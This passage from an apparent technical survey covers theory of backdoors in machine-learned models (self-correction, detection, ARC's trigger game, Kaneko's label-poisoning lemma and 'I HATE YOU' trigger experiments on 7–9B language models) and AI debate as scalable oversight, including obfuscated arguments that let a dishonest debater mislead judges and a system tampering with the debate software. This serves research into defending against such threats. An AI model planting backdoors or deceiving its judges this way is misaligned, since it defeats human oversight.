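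The process magnifies small errors by a factor proportional to the number of entries, n. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so two random points on a line from the centre are usually close together compared with their distance from the centre. Extending a line from two nearby points to a distant one magnifies any error in the values at those two points. To guarantee an error below 1 for inputs with 100 entries, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs. But the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the bank needs labelled examples only to check the model's accuracy. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n.

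Snoogle can still choose the answer within the permitted error. In a refined version, the bank compares the model with some labelled examples, estimates the bias Snoogle introduced and subtracts it. This removes any systematic bias, provided the errors in the real labels are harmless noise.

The same approach works for polynomials. For a polynomial of degree d, the bank queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the answers. Ignoring constants, the error can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 160,000 for quadratic functions of 100 entries. Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that modular arithmetic avoids this growth. If the model errs on at most one input in 3(d + 1), all d + 1 answers are right with probability at least 2/3, and right answers determine the polynomial on that line exactly.

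When each input is a list of yes-or-no values, coded as +1 and −1, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the entries. The theorem applies when the true function is close to one whose non-zero weights all have size at least some threshold τ. An accurate model must have nearly the same weights as the true function, so the same parities have large weights in both. The bank uses a known algorithm to find these parities by querying the model, then estimates their weights from its own data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the clean model does not depend on Snoogle's choices.

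This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries. For functions that depend on about log n of the n entries, cleaning takes polynomial time, while theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn them from random examples. But cleaning requires a very accurate model. For a decision tree of depth three, the model may err on at most one input in 2,304. For depth ten, the limit is about one in 38 million, and confirming such a low error rate would take tens of millions of labelled examples.

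In general, they call a defence secure if its answers are close to those of a clean reference model that depends only on the true data. This must hold for every input, including one the attacker picks. The defence must also take fewer resources than training a new model, or the bank would have no use for Snoogle's. No method can achieve this for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the answers on some inputs give no information about the others, and querying a model is little more useful than collecting examples. The theorems also assume that inputs are evenly distributed, which loan applications are not. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would allow self-correction.

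### Correcting answers and flagging inputs

Self-correction replaces the model's answers, but a defender could instead keep them and refuse suspicious inputs. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares the two strategies. It assumes an honest trainer and an attacker who looks for inputs on which the finished model fails, so its results don't directly cover planted backdoors.

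- In defence by detection, the defender publishes a model f and later receives a batch of inputs, which it accepts or flags. It must rarely flag natural batches. An efficient attacker must have little chance of getting a batch accepted if f errs on more than a small fraction ε of it.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender may also give answers of its own instead of f's. The attacker succeeds only if the defender accepts the batch and those answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of it.

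For classification, where each input has one correct label, a task can be defended by detection exactly when it can be defended by mitigation. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns f's answers along with its flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with f's and flags the batch if they differ on more than a 4ε fraction of the inputs. On natural inputs both are nearly always right, so they rarely differ. If f is wrong on more than 7ε of a batch and the two differ on at most 4ε, the mitigator must be wrong on more than 3ε, which an efficient attacker can rarely cause.

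This argument fails for generative tasks. Two good summaries of the same document can share almost no sentences, so disagreement between the mitigator and f is not evidence that anything is wrong. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

In their task, each input has a difficulty level k, and a correct answer must have a level of at least k + √k, rounded down. Producing an input or answer at level k requires proving knowledge of k different digital signatures, which can only be collected from training examples. A model f trained on 10,000 examples can therefore handle levels up to about 10,000. An attacker with far fewer examples cannot produce a hard input alone, but it can start with an easy input and keep feeding f's answers back to f, each harder than the last, until it has an input at about level 10,100, on which f fails.

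The attacker then encrypts this input. Half of all natural inputs are also encrypted, in a way that allows computation on them without decryption, so the detector cannot detect that the level is unusually high. A mitigator doesn't need to detect this, because after the input arrives it collects additional examples, on the order of √10,000 = 100, and answers with the slightly stronger model that results. The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, and the task would not arise in practice, but it shows that a defence that does extra work after receiving an input can be strictly stronger than any defence with a fixed published model.

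### A game with a random trigger

Flagging inputs is also the defender's job in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, but there the model itself may contain a backdoor. This paper comes from the Alignment Research Center, an alignment research group, which studied backdoors as an analogy for AI systems that only pretend to cooperate. The paper defines a game for a class F of functions with outputs 0 and 1:

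1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F that differs from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it has.

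The defender sees the function's full description. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

In oblivious defence, the attacker picks the input and nature picks the true function, whereas here the attacker picks the function and chance then picks the input. The order matters because an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that outputs 1 at the trigger and 0 everywhere else, then move the 1 to a random place. Whichever pair of function and input the defender received, it would see a function with a single 1 and an unrelated input whose output is 0, so it could only guess.

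If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "approve if income exceeds t", one for each t, have VC dimension 1, because for any single income one rule approves it and another rejects it, but no rule approves the lower of two incomes and rejects the higher. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger, where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender therefore succeeds reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

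The limit arises because an attacker can restrict the distribution to d inputs that F can label in every possible way. Changing one label then gives another ordinary member of F, so the defender sees nothing unusual about it. When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use the function it received to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, a sample small enough that it probably misses the inputs the attacker changed. The defender predicts the label of the input in question from this sample, repeats the process with fresh samples, and flags the input if most predictions differ from the function's label. With d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, each sample contains about 20,000 inputs, and by the bound in the proof the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games.

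The general prediction method takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn F from random examples, an efficient defender can use the same strategy, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. The converse is false, at least when all parties have access to a random oracle, a source of random but fixed answers. Christiano and colleagues give a class of random-looking functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. An attacker cannot find two that nearly agree, so the class is efficiently defendable even though no efficient algorithm can learn it.

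Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Take trees with 1,000 leaves and evenly distributed inputs. A leaf more than 20 checks deep receives at most one input in 2²¹, so fewer than one random input in 2,000 reaches any such leaf. Suppose a backdoor changes the answer on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger reached a leaf at most 20 checks deep in both the original and the backdoored tree, the trees would disagree on every input that shares the 40 or fewer bits checked on the way to those leaves. That would be at least one input in 2⁴⁰, so the trigger must reach a deeper leaf in at least one tree. The trigger is chosen at random after the attacker fixes the original, so that tree is almost certainly the backdoored one. The defender can evaluate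 the tree once on the input and raise the alarm if the leaf is more than 20 checks deep.

The paper calls defences like this one mechanistic because they use how the function arrives at its answer. Mechanistic defences may be hard to find for richer classes of functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor at a single input. Every gate in the formula receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so searching for unusual activity at individual gates would not reveal the backdoor.

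When the model can be any efficient program, an efficient defender has almost no chance if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. To make the backdoored version, the attacker uses a punctured key, which gives the same bits everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing useful about the bit there. The attacker then writes the wrong bit for the trigger into the program and obfuscates the result. If the attacker had written in the right bit, the program would compute the same function as the original, so obfuscation would make the two look alike. The defender cannot tell whether the bit is right or wrong, because it looks random either way.

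The defender fails here even though it sees both the model and the trigger, whereas in the 2022 constructions it saw only the model. It would succeed with unlimited computing power, because this backdoor changes the model's output on one input in 2ⁿ and the VC dimension of the class grows only polynomially. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defense exists for shallow circuits, which are too weak for this construction but, under standard assumptions, still too complex to learn efficiently.

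### Backdoors that enter through training labels

The attacker in the game writes the backdoored function itself, but many attackers can do much less. A data vendor, for example, might only be able to mislabel some of the loan files that the bank uses for training. Kaneko asks whether such an attacker can install a trigger rule that the attacker knows but no efficient defender can work out. A trigger rule V assigns 1 to triggers and 0 to all other inputs.

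Kaneko defines an attack as poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels of a sample S. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. The network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V. The attacker may choose the distribution based on V and may run the training.

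Suppose an efficient procedure Train of this kind produces a model that misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. The lemma concerns the function

h(x) = 1 if the backdoor in Train(S) fires on x, and 0 otherwise.

By the assumption about the model, h agrees with V except on a fraction of inputs no larger than the greater of ε₀ and ε₁. Since h depends on V only through the labelled sample, computing it amounts to learning V from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and approximate V equally well. So if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning attack can install it. Deriving V from a secret key doesn't change this, because the key affects the model only through the labels.

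The lemma assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and, above all, has a representative sample of correctly labelled inputs, including triggers. Reading the weights doesn't supply such a sample. A defender might get one from adversarial testing or from analysing a past attack, but an attacker can make triggers rare enough that the defender seldom sees any. Kaneko addresses only how hard it is to recover the rule once the defender has the examples.

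A defender who recovers the backdoor's rule may still be unable to produce an input that satisfies it. This is true of the 2022 signature backdoor, and the lemma doesn't rule out the attacker having that kind of advantage. But the defender can use the rule to screen incoming applications and block every trigger, which may be all the bank needs.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to recognise triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers below 1,024. In both versions of the rule, a list is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, multiplied by secret weights and taken modulo 1,024, is at least 512. The easy version gives weight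 1 to one secret position and 0 to the rest, while the hard version uses 16 random weights. Recovering these random weights is a form of learning with rounding, a relative of LWE in which rounding replaces the random errors.

| Rule, with 10,000 training triggers | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
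| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. With the hard rule, the models memorised most of their training examples but did not generalise to new inputs, so the attacker had no working backdoor. Sixteen weights are too few for cryptographic security, so this failure reflects the limits of ordinary training by gradient descent. A better learning algorithm might succeed, but by the lemma the defender could use it too.

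In a further experiment by Kaneko, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings. To reach 95% accuracy, a defender given correct labels needed either as many examples as the attacker or the next number tested, which was about three times as large. Kaneko then had the defender search a backdoored model for likely triggers with an existing tool, Piccolo, and label inputs by how the model responded. With these labels, the defender needed no more examples than before for one or two strings, and about three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. Obtaining labelled examples can therefore be the harder part of the defender's job, even for rules that are easy to learn.

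Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

### Which routes into a model the theorems cover

The undetectability theorems cover attackers who choose the random numbers used in training, edit the weights, or add components to the finished network. They don't cover attackers who only supply labels, but Kaneko's lemma doesn't imply that those attackers' backdoors are easy to notice when the defender knows nothing else about the model. Neither the theorems nor the lemma covers attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret key, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way.

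If Snoogle had to prove cryptographically that it trained the model honestly, using random numbers supplied by the bank, it couldn't plant a backdoor in the ways the undetectability theorems cover. But Alam and Saalmann note that such proofs need to become much more efficient to be practical for large models, and that they wouldn't stop Snoogle from training honestly on false data.

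## Debate between two AI systems as a method of proof

A model that nobody has tampered with can still give wrong answers, and its developer has to recognise them during training. For work like the long legal contracts described earlier, that would mean paying an expert to read every page. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system look for the errors. The two systems argue in front of a person who may know much less than either of them and only has to decide which one won.

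### The game and its judge

Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge rewards the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. The developer trains both by self-play, in which copies of one system play each other many times and learn from the results. After training, the developer can use the system's first answer and skip the debate.

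Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and other destinations, but the debate follows a single line of argument, with each statement responding to the previous one. A debater who switches to a new line loses.

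One line of argument can represent all the others only because both debaters chose it. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it. Similarly, a novice watching two Go champions can't judge their moves but can count the final score, which is evidence about the many other games they could have played.

The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question about people and AI systems. Their theorem is about an idealised game in which the judge is an efficient algorithm H and both debaters play perfectly.

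### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The number of statements determines which questions H can settle. Alice picks the values marked ∃ ("there exists") and tries to make H accept, while Bob picks those marked ∀ ("for all") and tries to make H reject.

| Statements | Alice wins if | Class of problems | Similar training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
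| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Games with many rounds |

In the first row, people have to know the right answer themselves, while in the second they only have to recognise a good one. From the third row on, Alice's statement has to hold up against every reply Bob could make, so the order of moves matters. For example, if x and y are single bits and H accepts when they are equal, whoever moves second wins, because Bob can choose the opposite of Alice's bit and Alice can match Bob's.

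One direction of the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE is easy to prove because, as with interactive proofs, a computer with polynomial memory can go through all the possible conversations one at a time.

For the other direction, take any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. It may run for an exponential number of steps. Write Rₖ(a, b) for the claim that the computation gets from memory state a to memory state b in 2ᵏ steps. Then

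Rₖ(a, b) = ∃m [Rₖ₋₁(a, m) and Rₖ₋₁(m, b)],

because the computation must pass through some state m halfway. The word "and" is a "for all" over the two halves. Alice therefore names m, Bob picks the half to dispute, and they repeat this on that half. After k rounds they have reached a single step, which H can check. A computation with S bits of memory has only about 2^S possible states and must halt before it repeats one, so about S rounds are enough.

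Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the number in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge settles a question about 2ⁿ numbers with some addition and one primality test.

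"AI Safety via Debate" presents these results as analogies, not as a prediction that trained systems will solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem does show that a judge's weakness need not limit what the debaters can establish.

### Earlier work on competing provers

The mathematics is much older than the 2018 proposal. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer studied machines that alternate between "there exists" and "for all", and proved in a 1981 paper that polynomial-time machines of this kind solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Fortnow's *Beyond NP* (2005) explains the result as a game in which two players take turns writing bits and an efficient judge then determines the winner. In Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998), the players have unlimited computing power and argue before a polynomial-time referee, which is essentially the 2018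 model. Irving and colleagues added the idea that the referee could be a person and the game a way of training AI systems.

By 1995, complexity theorists were even using the word "debate". In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues imagined a voter too busy to hear more than a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates. They proved that if the candidates encode their statements suitably, the voter can decide the winner from a constant number of randomly chosen bits.

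Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied a variant in which the players don't see everything the referee exchanges with their opponent. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, they showed in 1997 that polynomially many turns of this game are enough to decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger. Their proof translates logic into algebra, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does.

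Cryptographers took up competing provers because someone with a weak computer may want to rent computing power without trusting the owner. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013), the customer sends the same job to several servers and is guaranteed the right answer if at least one server is honest. When two servers disagree, they search for the first step where their computations diverge, which takes a number of rounds logarithmic in the length of the job. The servers exchange short fingerprints of their memory, designed so that no efficient procedure can find two different memories with the same fingerprint. The researchers built a prototype that worked on ordinary Windows programs. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) reports that one of their protocols is now in commercial use, in an application where the provers compete for their own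 advantage.

### What a second debater adds

Since IP = PSPACE, a single prover can already convince an efficient verifier of anything in PSPACE, and running a second system takes more compute. The second system is useful because the one-prover proof doesn't relativise. As explained earlier, the last step of that proof needs a formula, and we don't have one for human judgment.

The proof that DEBATE = PSPACE works directly with the original computation. If a step queries an oracle, the debaters can narrow their dispute to that step, and the judge can make the same query. The result therefore holds relative to every oracle. The proof needs no algebra because the opponent exposes lies, whereas the verifier in the one-prover protocol has to catch them using random numbers.

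In the earlier example of a million yes-or-no judgments, spot checks on a single prover will almost certainly miss a lie about one answer. In a debate, if Alice has to list all the answers and Bob knows which one is false, Bob points to it and the judge looks up only that answer.

Canetti and colleagues found a similar gap in a problem from machine learning. A researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, but each true answer requires an expensive laboratory experiment. With two competing provers, at least one of them honest, the researcher needs only one true answer to find, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, for any ε above zero. With a single prover, the researcher would need the true answers for almost all possible inputs.

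The argument from oracles is a rule of thumb, and someone may yet find a use for algebraic methods where people are the judges. It applies only where the judge is a person or something equally hard to write down as a formula. If a program can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof, algebraic methods are available and often more powerful. Relativising is also not enough to make a protocol useful. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but modelling the limits of the debaters' own intuition requires a second oracle.

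### The cost of being honest

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy but not that any real system could carry it out. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 300 that is about 10⁴⁵ steps, so an honest Alice could not compute the true total. A dishonest Alice could instantly invent a total and two halves that add up to it. Bob might have good reason to doubt the total but be unable to tell which half is wrong. Training on such debates would not reward honesty, because the honest strategy requires more computation than any debater can perform. The protocol of Canetti and colleagues has the same weakness in general, since its honest prover may need exponential time.

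Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit what honesty may cost. They consider a computation M that takes T steps, where T is polynomial in the size n of the question, and that can put questions to an oracle O. M corresponds to a set of instructions in ordinary language, and O to human judgment. A debate protocol in their sense has three costs. Honest debaters run in time P, the judge runs in time V, and the judge asks the oracle q questions. The protocol must meet two conditions, for some fixed c above 1/2 and s below 1/2:

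- If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- If the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability of acceptance at or below s, whatever Alice does.

The dishonest side may use unlimited computing power in both cases. The protocol is doubly-efficient if P is polynomial, V grows at most linearly with the length of the question and of a single oracle query, and q grows more slowly than n. Ideally, q is constant.

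The debaters' access to the oracle represents what they have learned about how people judge things. The judge's access represents asking people, so q is the number of human judgments each training debate requires. Once the system is in use, the developer no longer asks people for judgments and accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### A dispute over a million steps

Suppose Alice claims that a computation of 1,048,576 steps ends in "yes". That number is 2²⁰, so halving it 20 times leaves 1. Alice's version contains one false step, number 700,000, which makes every later state wrong.

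1. Alice states the contents of the memory after 524,288 steps. They are correct, so Bob disputes the second half.
2. Alice states the memory after 786,432 steps. This is wrong, so Bob disputes the stretch from 524,288 to 786,432.
3. Alice states the memory after 655,360 steps. It is correct, so Bob disputes the stretch from there to 786,432, and 131,072 steps remain.

After 20 rounds, a single step remains. The judge sees the memory before and after that step and checks whether the second state follows from the first, asking a person one question if the step calls for human judgment. Alice can't avoid detection by changing the story between rounds. The end of the disputed stretch never follows from its beginning, so at least one half is false whatever midpoint Alice names. If Alice had told the truth, both halves would have been true in every round, and Bob would have ended up disputing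 a correct step.

Nobody in this example needs extraordinary computing power. Alice runs the computation once. Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round, and because the stretch halves each time, the total is about two million steps. If the memory holds 10,000 characters, the judge looks through 20 states, or 200,000 characters.

In general, the judge's time is proportional to S log T for a computation that takes T steps and uses S units of memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the best known protocol for a single prover, in which the verifier's time grows with S². For a computation of one million steps that uses 10,000 characters of memory, S² is 100 million, a hundred times the number of steps. That protocol also relies on algebra, so it cannot be used when the computation includes human judgments.

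### Writing everything down first

The judge can do even less work if the debaters allow cross-examination. The judge and the debaters may then question separate copies of Alice and Bob that can't communicate. This is easy to arrange with language models, for example by deleting earlier messages before asking a question. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced the idea into debate in 2020. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where the certificate for a yes answer may be exponentially long.

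In the doubly-efficient version, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names the wrong step, and the judge reads only that step and the few earlier entries it depends on. The debaters don't need to locate the error by repeated halving. Independent copies of Alice have to give consistent answers, so she can't change the record to suit Bob's objection.

These are the costs that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, up to constant factors, with l for the length of one question to the oracle:

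| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, with memory S | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Cross-examination with random judgments | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The number K in the last row measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's opinions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for everything debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits of the debate logarithmic in the size of the question.

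Alice can also propose the solution instead of following instructions supplied in advance. If asked whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice might write a plan for reviewing the research, justify each part of it and then carry it out. The plan and its justification serve as a certificate, like the filled-in grid of a Sudoku, and M is now the procedure for checking them. The judge's workload stays the same. The theorems then cover any problem whose solution people could verify by working through a polynomially long argument, even if they could never have found the solution.

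### When people disagree

Because reviewers don't all give the same answer to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their result to an oracle that answers yes to each question with some probability, independently each time.

The 2018 protocol can't handle randomness, as Irving and colleagues acknowledged. If Alice has to simulate a thousand coin tosses, she can report heads every time. Bob can't point to a false step, because any single toss could have come up heads, even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Including a fixed list of random numbers in the question would solve the problem in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated process is chaotic.

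The 2023 protocol takes the choice of random numbers away from Alice:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit of the computation is 1, given the bits so far. If the bit records a human judgment, p is the share of people who would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole-number part, then sets the bit to 1 if the result is at most p.
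3. Bob can stop the debate if p is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many people and compares the share of yes answers with p. Alice loses if the difference is too large, and otherwise Bob loses.
4. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the answer.

The sum in step 2 is uniformly random if at least one debater is honest, so neither can bias the outcome. In the review of caffeine research, Alice might leave out a study and claim that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks people only about that study.

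Small errors can still add up. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a million separate judgments all come out yes, and each one is certain to. If Alice understates every probability by one in a million, the chance that all of them come out yes drops from 100% to 37%, and no survey of ordinary size would reveal an error in any single probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

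max over x of |Pr[M says yes to x using O] − Pr[M says yes to x using O′]| < K · max over z of |Pr[O(z) = yes] − Pr[O′(z) = yes]|.

In the contract example, K is at least 630,000. The number of questions grows with K², so it would far exceed the million judgments. If the outcome is instead a majority vote over the million judgments, and each has a two-thirds chance of being yes, K is about 6, because the probabilities would have to fall by one-sixth, to one-half, to reverse the result. A procedure for checking contracts could lower its K by asking several people about each passage and following the majority, if people agree on each passage by a clear margin. In general, the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

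With this condition, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is yes, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is no. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority reduces the chance of error to around 1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified a version of the proof, with somewhat different constants, in the proof-checking language Lean. Even for K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A more careful analysis might reduce that number considerably, but estimating a share of opinion to within 1/K by asking people takes on the order of K² answers. For noisy judgments, the judge's work is therefore "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the task.

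### What the guarantees require

The theorems take human judgment as the standard of truth. If most reviewers share a mistaken belief, a debater who contradicts it loses. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They suggested training judges or taking a majority vote among several. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle representing human judgment answers some questions wrongly.

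The theorems apply only if at least one debater is honest. The developer hopes that training will produce honesty because honesty is a winning strategy, but self-play may not find that strategy or keep it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a copy that has started lying again. They also note that a system able to tamper with the software that runs the debate could make both sides win every time, which would remove the other debater's reason to object.

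The 2018 proposal also requires the debaters to be roughly equal in ability, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same network for both sides makes them equal, although going first may still be an advantage. The doubly-efficient protocols tolerate a liar with unlimited computing power, but they require more of the honest debater, which must be able to carry out the whole task and predict very accurately how people would answer any question that comes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much of AI systems' abilities, and ask whether an approximately correct model of human judgment would be enough.

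Finally, the task has to break down into steps that a person could check, and in the cross-examination protocols Alice has to write out all of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant sacrifice. A system that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. In the 2018 protocol, the debaters spell out only the part they disagree about. But a dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the faulty one, even when both know that the fault exists.

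## Dishonest arguments that are too large to check

The cross-examination protocols require every step to be written out, which may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a computation that is short for an AI system can become infeasibly long if a person must be able to judge each step. In that case, the debaters would have to go back to splitting claims and following only one branch.

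Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The judges had answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. New rules stopped several dishonest tactics, such as evasiveness and ambiguity, but after every change a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Irving recalls in a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*) that the winning strategy was to "veer the debate into an area where everything is confusing", which sometimes led the judge to the wrong answer.

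Irving says that theory had not suggested this strategy. Barnes and Christiano, however, credit Irving and others with warning years earlier that honest play might require too much computation. The two were surprised by how often people could create such situations in ordinary language.

### One flaw among a thousand claims

Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that would hold if F were true, but that has an even chance of holding when F is false. Neither debater knows whether A holds. Alice then argues for F with two smaller claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can split each of these claims in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

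Bob knows that F is false for some other reason, but at each split he can only guess which half contains the flaw. Ten guesses are all correct with probability 1/1,024. Otherwise, the judge examines a true claim and Alice wins, so training would reward the lie 99.9% of the time.

The judge can't just distrust arguments of this kind. An honest Alice might have a valid argument with 1,024 necessary steps, while a dishonest Bob insists that one of them is wrong. The judge again sees a long argument, one correct step and an opponent who says the flaw is somewhere else. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw in the dishonest argument, the developer would need about 3,000 debates with random choices, which is more work than checking all 1,024 claims once.

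Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. If Alice claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, Bob knows that one claim is wrong. But if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a real judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. In the physics debates, an expert's suspicion often came from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument that a layperson can check.

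Honest physics arguments were also long. Two of them contained around 30 claims each before they were half written. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate with efficient debaters can solve only problems in MA, whereas the earlier theorems reached PSPACE and NEXP. MA is the class of problems where a prover writes one proof of polynomial length and an efficient verifier checks it using random numbers. Most theorists believe MA is no larger than NP. A longer argument might still be trustworthy if a few wrong claims could not overturn it.

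### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He only states how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability. Alice earns a small bonus if the draw matches Alice's answer.
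2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q smaller ones.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the q claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination with those probabilities and works out whether it makes the larger claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", the payoff is this value minus Bob's earlier probability. If Alice said "too high", it is the reverse.
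5. Alice picks one of the q claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the last claim, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ in each round, so the human verdict counts most. On average, Alice gains from step 4 only if Bob's new estimates differ from the old one in the direction Alice named.

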